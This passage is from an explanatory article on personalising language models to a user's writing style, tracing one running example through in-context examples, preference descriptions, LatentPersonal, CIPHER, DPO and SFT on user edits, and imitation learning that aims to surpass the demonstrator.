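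They then examined the internal activations of three Qwen3 models. A simple linear readout could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well whether the prompt contained no solved puzzles or 32. But erasing this map of neighbours from the activations damaged the answers more when the prompt contained solved puzzles. The examples had led the model to use the map without improving the map itself.

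This is good evidence that examples can convey a task, at least in a puzzle with one right answer. But models also copy, as Mistral 7B did with the bad drafts in Cho and colleagues' prompts.

### More examples, or a description of them?

A prompt can hold far more than seven emails, and using dozens or hundreds of examples is called many-shot prompting. A common alternative is to search the user's past work and include only the pieces most relevant to the current request. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, on two tasks with 200 users each. A frozen 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to predict which of 15 categories a user would give a news article, or how many stars out of five they would give a product.

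| Past examples in the prompt | Correct news category | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69.5% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 76.0% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 78.5% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 79.0% | 0.25 |

Three examples produced about four-fifths of the improvement that twenty did. Matsutani and colleagues also saw their gains level off. The first few examples produce most of the improvement if they are well chosen, but choosing them well requires a longer history to search.

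Byrne and colleagues also tested written descriptions. They gave the model up to 24 of a user's past choices and asked for a short summary of the person's preferences, with up to six decision rules and six condensed examples. They then gave the model this description instead of the past choices. When they used a hand-written instruction to produce the description, the model scored 77.5% on news categories, level with its score from five or ten examples. On star ratings its average error was 0.40, hardly better than with one well-chosen example. Byrne and colleagues think the summary loses the user's exact calibration. It can record that a reviewer is strict without showing, as an actual review does, whether "does the job" earns three stars or four.

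The same thing probably happens with prose, although these tests involved only labels. The instruction "Brief, direct, no greeting" would get Maya a shorter email, but it would not show how brief she is or that she puts the reason after the request.

How well a description works also depends on who writes it and which model reads it. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that a frozen model personalised its answers much better when a person had written out the user's preferences from past interactions. In *PROTTT*, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026) gave profiles written by GPT-5-mini to a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and its average error on star ratings rose from 2.1 to 3.0. The advantage of descriptions is that Maya can read and correct them. CIPHER, a method covered in the next section, infers descriptions from a user's edits.

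### Sixteen numbers for each person

LatentPersonal, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces the description with a short list of numbers. It inserts one more factor into LoRA's correction to the frozen weights W:

W + B · diag(z) · A

Here z is a list of 16 numbers, and diag(z) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The developer trains B and A once, on examples from many users, and then freezes them too. Only z differs from person to person. The product BA is a sum of 16 fixed changes to the model, and each number in z sets how strongly to apply one of them. If one change shortened the text and another made it more formal, Maya's z would have a higher number for the first and a lower number for the second. Nobody decides in advance what the 16 changes do.

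The system runs Maya's examples through the frozen model, averages the resulting activations, and passes the average to a small network that computes z. The system does no further training on her examples. Computing z took 0.02 seconds for one example and 0.07 for eight, compared with about 0.36 seconds to fit an ordinary LoRA correction.

The shared training rehearses this situation. For each training user, the system draws between 1 and 16 examples, computes z from them, and tests the adapted model on four other examples by the same person. The loss is

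Loss = (SFT loss on the four other examples) + 0.01 × KL( q(z | examples) ‖ N(0, I) )

The network returns a probability distribution q over possible values of z, and the KL term penalises q for differing from a standard bell curve. Storing information in z increases this penalty, which makes the network less likely to record incidental details, such as one email being about a budget review.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on users who had taken no part in training. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on four collections of personalised conversations and answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored each output from 1 to 10 for how well its content suited the user.

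| Collection | Method | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | Few-shot prompting | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| | LoRA | 5.57 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 6.26 |
| | LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 5.92 | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | Few-shot prompting | 4.11 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 5.84 |
| | LoRA | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| | LatentPersonal | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.30 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | Few-shot prompting | 4.87 | 5.51 | 6.07 | 6.39 |
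| | LoRA | 5.97 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 6.40 |
| | LatentPersonal | 6.14 | 6.27 | 6.35 | 6.42 |
| PIR | Few-shot prompting | 4.19 | 5.16 | 5.89 | 6.51 |
| | LoRA | 4.28 | 5.25 | 5.72 | 6.67 |
| | LatentPersonal | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.58 |

With a single example, LatentPersonal beats prompting by 2.1 points on HiCUPID and 1.3 on PersonaMem. Its lead on PRISM and PIR is about 0.2, well inside the margin of error. With eight examples, prompting has caught up on every collection except HiCUPID. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen examples on three of the collections. Prompting is ahead on all three when the model is Llama, and the two methods are about level when it is a Qwen model. On a separate score for tone and layout, which is closer to what Maya cares about, the methods are level on two collections at sixteen examples and prompting is ahead on the third.

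The comparison is also a little unfair to prompting, because LatentPersonal was trained on data from other users in the same collection and the prompted model was not. When Chen and colleagues removed the personal numbers, z, and kept the rest of the method, the score on HiCUPID with one example was 4.72. So about 40% of the lead over prompting remains without z, and may come from learning what answers in that collection look like. The rest does seem to be personal, since the model did better with a user's own z than with another user's or the average over all users.

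Few personalisation methods are tested to see whether the user's information improves their results, and some would fail. Park and colleagues tested P2P, which generates personal weights from a user's profile, by having it predict which arguments would persuade a given person. It scored 0.570 with the real profile and 0.571 with an empty one, where 0.5 is chance.

Byrne and colleagues tried to learn a better text instruction for producing descriptions, to be shared across users, and failed. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instruction using the model's mistakes on 40 users, then kept the version that scored best on 30 others. With that version, the model got 76.5% of news categories right on the 200 test users, compared with 77.5% for the hand-written instruction the optimiser started from. The errors on star ratings were 0.43 and 0.40, respectively. Neither difference is significant.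 Even an instruction optimised on scrambled data, where each description came from a stranger's history, did about as well (74.0% and 0.43).

Their explanation is that the optimiser's score did not depend on whose history the model saw, so there was nothing personal to learn. The evidence for this is thin. The score was 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones, which is 50 correct answers against 48 on a test of two questions for each of 30 users. Sixty questions are too few to show that the true difference is zero. In the larger test, a description of a random stranger gave 66.5% on news and a basic description of the right user gave 74.5%, so the history probably does matter. Still, in practice the optimisation added nothing to a decent handwritten instruction. LatentPersonal may have done better because it adjusts the model directly and gets a training signal from every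 token of a user's text, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

### How close do the imitations come?

Most of those tests concern what a user would choose or want to hear. Imitating how a person writes is harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* tests this on four collections of writing by everyday authors, using authorship classifiers, style measurements and detectors of machine-written text. Examples in the prompt helped, but the models still missed much of each writer's style, especially in informal writing and in collections with very different styles. Choosing examples of similar length or content made a moderate difference but did not solve the problem.

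Published authors should be easier to imitate, since their books are often in a model's training data. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had graduate training in creative writing. The writers and the models produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. The judges included 28 readers with the same kind of training, who compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

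The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations to those of a prompted model, but their preference reversed once the model was fine-tuned on a particular author. Detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning, which removed typical machine habits, such as a high density of clichés, that had counted against the prompted passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among experts, and also that lay readers preferred the AI's writing to the human writers'.

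This doesn't mean Maya should train a model. She has only seven emails to train it on, not an author's complete works, and text that escapes a detector doesn't necessarily sound like a particular writer. The readers who objected to prompted prose were also specialists in literary style, whereas Tom is not a specialist and only wants to know when the meeting is.

### Demonstrating a task instead of a text

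A demonstration can also be a sequence of actions. Suppose Maya plans every work trip by looking up trains, then hotels near the venue, then a map of the route. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets her carry out this routine once and have AI agents repeat it. The extension revives programming by demonstration, using language models instead of hand-coded rules.

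ALLOY logs Maya's clicks, typing and page visits. One model infers her goals and constraints from the log, another groups the actions into phases, and a third combines the two into a chart of sub-tasks, each with its own written prompt. Maya can rearrange the chart or edit the prompts. To reuse the chart, she types what is different, such as the city. The system replaces the old details with placeholders, then fills in the new details. The models' weights never change, so ALLOY is another way of turning examples into a description.

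Twelve people aged 20 to 24 tested ALLOY. Each did three web tasks: one with ALLOY, one with a single agent that followed a written prompt, and one with a workflow the participant assembled by hand. The table shows how many were satisfied with the first attempt.

| Task | ALLOY | Written prompt | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on social media | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
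| Gathering news on visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The completion counts don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that ALLOY outperformed both alternatives and that its advantages grew as tasks got harder. ALLOY's whole lead over the written prompt comes from the easiest task. On the two harder tasks, the prompt succeeded six times out of eight and ALLOY five. Only four people used each method on each task, so one different outcome could change the ranking.

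The evidence about participants' experience is stronger. On the harder tasks, they rated their overall experience with ALLOY at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for prompting, and reported half the cognitive demand. Several said they had started without a complete plan and worked it out as they went, which a written prompt makes difficult. All twelve adapted their ALLOY workflow to a similar task within two attempts, but nobody tried this with the other methods.

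Like a single email, a recording shows only one case. ALLOY stores a single sequence of steps, with no conditions or loops, so it has no record of what Maya would do if the hotels near the venue were full. The recording may also capture passwords and private pages.

### When is training worth its cost?

A model must process the examples in a prompt at every request, whereas it can be trained on them once. Park and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their method, PROTTT, gives each user a small set of extra weights and trains them briefly on that person's history, from a starting point learned on other users. In the persuasion task, putting the full history in the prompt took 18,900 tokens and 274 milliseconds per request. PROTTT took 748 tokens and 26 milliseconds, after 2.8 seconds of training per user. It saves about a quarter of a second per request, so the time saved exceeds a new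 user's training time after 12 requests, not counting the time spent learning the shared starting point.

PROTTT was also more accurate than putting the full history in the prompt. It scored 0.624 on persuasion, while the full history scored 0.475, no better than guessing. On star ratings, its average error was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the full history. But the underlying model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and models of that size make poor use of long prompts. On the same rating task, though with different users, the 30-billion-parameter model in Byrne and colleagues' experiment had an error of 0.50 without any information about the user. Anyone who can use a larger model would probably gain more from doing so than from personal training.

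Training saves almost nothing when the history is short. In Park and colleagues' work, adding a user's five latest records to the prompt added less than 5 milliseconds per request. Maya's seven emails would take up even less room than those records, so she has little to gain in speed from training. Keeping the emails in the prompt also gives her some control. She can include her emails to clients when she writes to a client and those to Tom when she writes to Tom, whereas a model trained on all seven has to infer which style applies.

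A prompt is the sensible first choice for someone with a handful of examples and access to a strong model, and a written description is worth adding if she wants something she can check. Training makes sense for a small model that has to run on her own machine, for a long history that would otherwise have to be processed with every request, or for a writer with several books' worth of text and readers who notice clichés. LatentPersonal suits a company more than an individual, because it needs data from many users before it can help a new one. It worked best for people who had given only one or two examples, as most users of a new product will have.

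## What can a model learn from the edits users make?

Writing or collecting seven emails for a model takes Maya some effort, but correcting a draft takes no extra effort because she has to fix a bad email anyway before she sends it. If a writing tool keeps both the draft and the version she sends, each correction gives it a new example from someone who cares how the email turns out. In DITTO's user study, by contrast, people edited GPT-4's drafts because the researchers had asked for demonstrations. However, Maya may send an email that is still well short of what she wanted, so her edits may show only some of the changes she would have liked.

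### One edit, three kinds of feedback

Suppose Maya tells the model to ask Tom to move Thursday's budget review to Monday, and then edits its draft:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | Hi Tom, could we possibly move Thursday's budget review to Monday? |
| Sent | Can we move Thursday's budget review to Monday at 10? |

The sent version is a demonstration, so a developer can use it for SFT. The model wrote seven of its ten words, but SFT has the most effect on tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and here those are probably the user's words, "Can" and "at 10".

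The developer can use the two versions as a comparison for DPO, with the sent email as the preferred one. Training raises the probability of the seven shared words in the sent email and lowers it in the other version, so these effects largely cancel, and most of the remaining effect is on the words Maya changed.

The edit also gives the developer a number, the edit distance, which measures how much Maya changed. She deleted "Hi", "Tom" and "possibly", replaced "could" with "can", and inserted "at" and "10". That is six changes to an 11-word draft, or 6 / 11 = 0.55. The edit distance can serve as a negative reward. The developer can train a second model to predict how heavily Maya would edit a given draft, and then train the language model to write drafts with a low predicted edit distance. However, the number doesn't show what was wrong, and it treats all words alike. Changing "Monday" to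 "Tuesday" would count as one change, the same as deleting "possibly", although the wrong day is a more serious mistake because Tom would miss the meeting.

### Turning edits into a description

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to use edits without training the model. In their setting, called PRELUDE, a user and a model work through T rounds. In round t, the user supplies a context xₜ, such as notes for an email. The model writes a draft yₜ, the user edits it to yₜ′, and the system records the edit distance cₜ. The goal is to minimise the total edit distance, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. The researchers assume that the edits are driven by a hidden preference, which can be described in words and may vary with the context. Before each draft, the system has to infer this preference from earlier edits.

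CIPHER is their algorithm for making the guess. In each round it does the following:

1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the k most similar past contexts.
2. It asks the language model to merge the preference descriptions stored with those contexts into one.
3. It puts the merged description in the prompt, and the model writes the draft.
4. It compares the draft with the user's edited version. If the edit distance is above a threshold, it asks the language model for a description of the preference that would explain the edit. Otherwise, it keeps the description it has just used.
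5. It stores the description with the new context.

If Maya cuts a greeting from an email to Tom, CIPHER might store "brief, no greeting" and retrieve it the next time she writes to a colleague. Her emails to clients would have their own descriptions. Step 4 uses a threshold because a language model prompted to explain a nearly empty edit would infer that Maya has no preferences. But the threshold also makes CIPHER treat few or no edits as approval, so if Maya sends a poor draft because she is in a hurry, the system stores the wrong description as though she had confirmed it.

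Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document. For Wikipedia pages it was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and for emails about personal problems it was "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The researchers didn't tell the writer which type each document was. When they only asked the simulated user to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already fitted the preference, so they had it check first whether any edit was needed.

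The table gives the average number of tokens the user changed per document, calculated from the totals for 200 rounds. The methods that retrieve past cases all used five cases and the same retrieval tool.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description, from the early rounds only | 326 | 123 |
| One description, updated every round | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 193 | 162 |
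| Similar past edits, with a preference inferred before writing | 204 | 121 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 50 |
| True preference placed in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% on summaries and 68% on emails. The paper's headline figure of 73% for emails comes from a version that used a different retrieval tool and did worse on summaries. CIPHER also kept prompts short, using about 300,000 tokens over 200 summaries, compared with 800,000 for placing past edits in the prompt and 150,000 for no learning.

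Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning at all. CIPHER only partly avoids this problem. On summaries, its inferred preference was closest to the correct one in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. It also mixed up preferences between document types. By round 19, its description for Wikipedia pages correctly included bullet points, but it also included a question-and-answer style that belonged to film reviews.

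CIPHER did much better than putting past edits in the prompt, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Byrne and colleagues, where a written description of a reviewer predicted star ratings less well than the reviewer's own past ratings. The difference may arise because the simulated user's whole preference in the CIPHER test was a short list of adjectives, which a short description could fully capture. Maya's habits may be harder to capture in a list.

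There is little evidence from people. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one by CIPHER and one written with past edits in the prompt, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 pairs. In a separate test, three people edited summaries to fit a preference they had been given. Their edits totalled 211 on average for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for summaries written with knowledge of that preference. But these people were following instructions, so the test doesn't measure how they edit for themselves.

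### What a partial edit teaches

CIPHER leaves the model's weights alone. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, asked what happens when a developer trains on the edits instead. In their analysis, the reference model writes a draft y for a prompt x, and the user turns it into y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y). The cost of a draft, c(x, y), is the average edit distance it leads to. The ideal model has the same form as the best solution in RLHF, with cost in place of reward:

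π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( −c(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here "ideal" means that the drafts need little editing and the model stays close to the reference. A fault that Maya never corrects adds no editing, so it doesn't count as a fault in the theory.

The central assumption concerns how users edit. Misra and colleagues call it the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

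If the ideal model is four times as likely to write Maya's short email as the long one, then Maya must be four times as likely to cut the long email down to the short one as to expand the short one into the long one. She may sometimes make a draft worse, but her edits tend to improve it. Misra and colleagues also assume that she has a probability of at least γ of turning any given draft into the best possible response in a single edit.

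Under the balance equation, edits behave like ordinary comparisons. If a pair contains y and y′, the probability that y′ is the edited version is

σ( [c(x, y) − c(x, y′)] / β )

This is the Bradley–Terry rule with cost instead of reward, so it justifies using DPO on edits even though Maya never chose between two samples. (The paper's formula omits β, but its definitions require it.) It is unclear how well the assumption describes people. Misra and colleagues work out only one example in full, a user who jumps to the best text with probability γ and otherwise picks a text at random.

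Their next result, the contraction lemma, describes how far one round of editing gets. They measure the distance between two distributions of text on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. Then

distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

The proof has two steps. First, if the drafts already came from the ideal model, edits in opposite directions would cancel out and leave the overall mix of texts unchanged. Second, whatever the draft, at least a fraction γ of the edits end at the same best response, so editing reduces the distance between the drafts and the ideal by at least that fraction. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the edited texts are at most 0.6 from the ideal. If γ is 0.9, they are at most 0.08 from it.

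SFT copies the edited texts, so it inherits whatever distance remains. Misra and colleagues' bound for SFT, slightly simplified, is

shortfall ≤ ε + constant × (1 − γ) × distance(π_ref, π*)

where the shortfall is how much worse the trained model does than the ideal one. The developer can make ε as small as she likes by collecting more edits, and the number she needs grows in proportion to 1/ε². But more edits do not reduce the second term. It is small only if users usually finish the job or if the original drafts were already good.

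The bounds for DPO and for learning from cost have no such leftover term, but both methods can need far more data. The number of edits that DPO needs is proportional to

C × log(|Π| / δ) / ( β² × σ′(−V)² × ε² )

Here |Π| is the number of models the developer is choosing among, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C is large when the recorded pairs say little about the outputs those models would write, and V limits how far the models' probabilities can move from the reference. Learning from cost needs a number of edits proportional to

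[ log(|Π| / δ) + C*² × d × log(|F| / δ) ] / ε²

where F is the set of candidate cost functions, d measures how complex they are, and C*² is large when the reference model rarely writes what the ideal model would. This bound doesn't need the balance equation. But it applies to a cautious version of the method that assumes the highest cost consistent with the data, and Misra and colleagues say this is impractical to compute in general. The formulas are more useful for showing what each method depends on than for telling a developer how many edits to collect.

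To illustrate the leftover term in SFT, suppose every draft has the same four faults: a greeting, a hedge such as "possibly", a request in the last line and a long sign-off. Maya is busy, so she fixes two at random before sending each email, which leaves each fault in half of the emails she sends. SFT treats those emails as correct, so a model that copies them perfectly will write drafts with two faults each. Training on more emails like these would only make the model match that pattern more closely.

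DPO uses the same edits differently, by comparing each draft with the email Maya sent. In about fifty of a hundred pairs, the greeting appears in both versions, so those pairs provide little information about it. In the others, it appears only in the draft. The same is true of the other three faults, so the model can learn that all four are bad even though every email contains at least one of them. This depends on Maya varying what she fixes. If she always cut the greeting and the hedge and left the rest, the model would learn almost nothing about the request or the sign-off.

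SFT could also teach the model to write drafts with no faults, but it would take another round of collecting edits and training. Maya would edit the new drafts, which have two faults each, and the developer would train the model on her edited versions, which would have none.

### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on the tasks that Gao and colleagues had created. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every item in the hidden preference, while a "weak" user edited for only some of the items, picked at random for each draft. Each training set had 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, all from one kind of user. Testing used 200 new rounds, all with the strong user. Scores are the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

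| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT greatly improved the summaries when the training edits were complete and barely changed them when the edits were partial. The difference on emails was in the same direction but small. DPO beat SFT in both columns for weak users, and on emails it did equally well with either kind.

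The theory does not explain why DPO on the strong user's summaries scored 1.08, worse than no training. Edits that satisfied every preference should have been the best data available. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, according to Misra and colleagues, who cut off any output that had repeated itself for 200 characters. Repetition may not fully explain the score, because an edit distance can exceed 1 on this scale only if the edited text is longer than the draft, which must have happened in at least some rounds.

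A likely cause is that the DPO loss can fall even while the model becomes less likely to write the better text. The early ensemble's results support this explanation, because it adds a multiple of the SFT loss, which works against this, and the score on the same data fell from 1.08 to 0.21. But the early ensemble also tended to produce repetitive text, and for emails from the weak user it did no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong weight for the SFT loss there.

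The late ensemble avoids having to choose one method in advance. It keeps the models trained by SFT, DPO and the early ensemble, and decides during use which one writes the next draft. After trying each of them once, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √( log t / N )

where t is the current round and N is the number of drafts that model has written. The second term favours models that have had few chances. The late ensemble was never the best method in the table, since it spends some rounds on worse models, but it was never far behind the best one either. Calculated from the averages above, its largest gap was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the early ensemble. Misra and colleagues' own measure of the worst gap makes the two almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.161.

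The main pattern held when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the user in the test. DPO on the strong user's summaries was again worse than no training (0.97 compared with 0.85), and the early ensemble was again best on summaries, so the results don't depend on one model's editing habits. But both users were language models with the same hidden preferences.

### How real users edit

The simulated users read every draft, knew what they wanted and changed a draft only to get closer to it. Maya might leave a draft alone because she likes it, because she doesn't care about this particular email, or because she hasn't read it properly. The edit cost is zero in all three cases, so CIPHER would store its current description and the late ensemble would credit whichever model wrote the draft.

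*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers who had accepted code suggestions from a model. Most suggestions ended up either nearly intact or completely deleted, which suggests that partial correction, the case Misra and colleagues studied, is not the usual outcome with code. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases they added less than 5% of the final code themselves. A deletion is evidence that something was wrong with a suggestion, but it provides no better version to train a model on. The suggestions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so the proportions may differ for newer ones.

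Users edit a model's output more often than they complain about it. Liang and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 developers at Google, who edited the code by hand after 62% of the changes they accepted from an assistant and wrote a new prompt after only 12%. A system that learned only from follow-up messages would miss most of these corrections.

A late edit can also reflect a new goal. In Liang and colleagues' data, 56% of the recorded edits changed what the code does. Some of these must have corrected mistakes, but others probably came from developers who had moved on to the next feature. The typical record covers about 50 minutes, but the longest covers 283 days, and a change made after nine months is weak evidence about the original suggestion. Similarly, if Tom replied that Monday was a holiday and Maya changed the email to Tuesday, training on her edit would teach the model that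 it should have written "Tuesday" originally. Keeping only edits from the first few minutes would remove many such cases, but it would also discard corrections of real mistakes that users discover later.

Users also add information the model never had, as Maya did with "at 10", since her request didn't mention a time. If the developer trains on enough edits like this, the model may learn that emails about meetings should include a time and start inventing one. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, looked for such edits in 30,000 medical notes that a commercial product had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 by hand and agreed with 80% of the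 flags. Because that check was so small, the correctly flagged notes could make up anywhere from about a third to a half of the total.

These notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues ran their training experiment on public hospital records. They had three small models draft summaries of patients' stays and used GPT-5.5 to edit the drafts towards what the clinicians had written. After SFT on the edited summaries, the models included more of the clinicians' medical terms but also made more unsupported claims. For one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, the score for matching terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

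To fix this, they had GPT-5.5 label every change in an edit and undo the unsupported ones before training. In Maya's email, that would mean removing "at 10" and keeping the rest. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the untrained model in nine. The clinicians' edits were partly artificial, so the experiment demonstrates the danger and a plausible fix, but not how often the problem would occur in a deployed product.

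A stricter filter also removed changes of personal style, such as a preference for bullet points. This makes sense for a hospital tool that serves many clinicians, but it would remove what Maya wants the model to learn. Personal changes are also difficult to identify reliably. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether a change was personal in only 13 of 25 cases.

Real edits can train a model both to write text and to revise it. Liang and colleagues trained six small models on developers' edits to predict the final version of a piece of code from the first edit. The training improved their predictions, though the best large models still did better on a separate set of 15 problems. On these problems, 71% of the large models' errors came from undoing what the developer had just changed. For prose, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a system that finds awkward phrases and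 rewrites them, using a reward model built from edits to score the candidates. The reward model measures general writing quality, however, so the system might well put back the greeting that Maya had cut.

None of this shows that training on real users' edits leaves them with less to correct in the next draft, but a trial in a live product could measure that. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a trial in which developers used either the standard Gemini model or a version fine-tuned for their company. Code from the fine-tuned version survived into the final submission at a 16.8% higher rate. A similar trial for Maya would compare how much she edits drafts from the original model and from one trained on last month's corrections.

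## Can a model do better than the person who demonstrated?

Suppose that in one email out of five, Maya forgets to say which meeting she wants to move, and Tom has to write back and ask. A model trained on her emails might pick up her style without this mistake, and so write better emails than she does. SFT is poorly suited to this, as it was to Maya's half-corrected drafts. Methods that infer a goal from the demonstrations, or train the model on its own text, often do better than SFT, but there is little evidence that the resulting models write better than the demonstrator.

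### The limits of copying

The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces each possible email as often as Maya does. A model that matched her perfectly would therefore also fail to name the meeting in one email out of five, and its average reward would equal hers. A developer can improve on this a little by having the model always choose the most probable wording, which removes occasional slips. Pooling several people's examples can have a similar effect. But if Maya nearly always forgot to name the meeting, the most probable email wouldn't name it either.

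A real model can also do worse than Maya. During SFT, it predicts each token of her emails from the words she wrote before it, but when it writes an email, it has to continue from its own words. If it opens with "I hope this finds you well", none of her emails shows how to continue, so further mistakes become more likely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that behaviour that looks robust when a model continues carefully chosen text can be brittle when it continues its own.

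Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose that the model has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each token, and that one mistake spoils everything from that token on. The expected number of spoiled tokens in a text of H tokens is then about

ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ ε × H² / 2

With ε = 0.001, a 25-token email has 0.3 spoiled tokens on average, while an email ten times as long has 29, about ninety times as many. DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm, reduces this problem by letting the model act and asking the expert what she would have done at each point it reached. Its worst-case error grows with H instead of H², provided the expert can recover from the model's mistakes.

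### Do errors compound in language models?

Recent theory suggests that this picture is too pessimistic for SFT. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem by Foster and colleagues, which shows that with the log-probability loss used in SFT, DAgger needs at least as many demonstrations as copying in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

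Zhang and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles and maths problems. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model, which guaranteed that the student could represent the expert. SFT on the expert's solutions brought the student up to the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns from the probabilities the expert gives them, was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. SFT fell well short only when the solutions came from a source the student could not fully represent, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

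Maya is more like that second kind of source. A small model probably can't represent everything behind her emails, including what she knows about Tom. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the theory requires training to find the exact minimum of the SFT loss, which is not possible for models like these. It also notes that no known study has measured how much falling short of that minimum matters.

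Demonstrators also make slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this by supposing that at each token the demonstrator follows a clean version of herself with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows some other distribution, ν:

π_noisy = (1 − η) × π_clean + η × ν

The aim is for the model to write what the person would have written without slips, which would mean doing better than the person who wrote the examples. Sriraman and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of demonstrations, the number needed can grow as fast as 1 / (1 − η)^H, where η is the chance of a slip at each token, H is the number of tokens, and (1 − η)^H is the chance of writing the whole text without a slip. If Maya slips on 2% of tokens, about 60% of her 25-token emails are clean, but only one in 156 of her 250-token emails would be. If the model writes the text and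 the noisy expert responds at each token, the number of rounds needed grows only with H².

In their experiments on modular addition and school maths problems, this kind of training clearly beat copying when the expert was noisy, and did about as well as copying when the expert was not. That fits Zhang and colleagues' results, since the expert in that study was a well-trained model with no added noise.

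Maya can't say what she would write next after every token of every draft. An expert can more easily take over a task partway through, and *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) tests this approach on software bugs. The student model starts the task and a stronger model finishes it. A student trained on 961 corrected attempts and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 23 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified than one trained on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. Maya does something similar whenever she keeps the opening of a draft and rewrites the rest, which shows how she would continue from the model's own text.

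### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning also uses the model's own text, but it needs no further help from the expert. It alternates between two steps. In the first, the model writes drafts, and the developer adjusts a reward r so that the demonstrations score higher than the drafts. In the second, the developer trains the model to earn more of this reward while staying close to the reference model. The reward changes in the direction

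(1/β) × ( E_demo[∇r] − E_model[∇r] )

where ∇r is the direction that raises the reward of a given text. If the drafts contain pleasantries and Maya's emails don't, the reward for pleasantries falls. Once the drafts no longer contain them, that part of the difference disappears and the reward for them stops changing.

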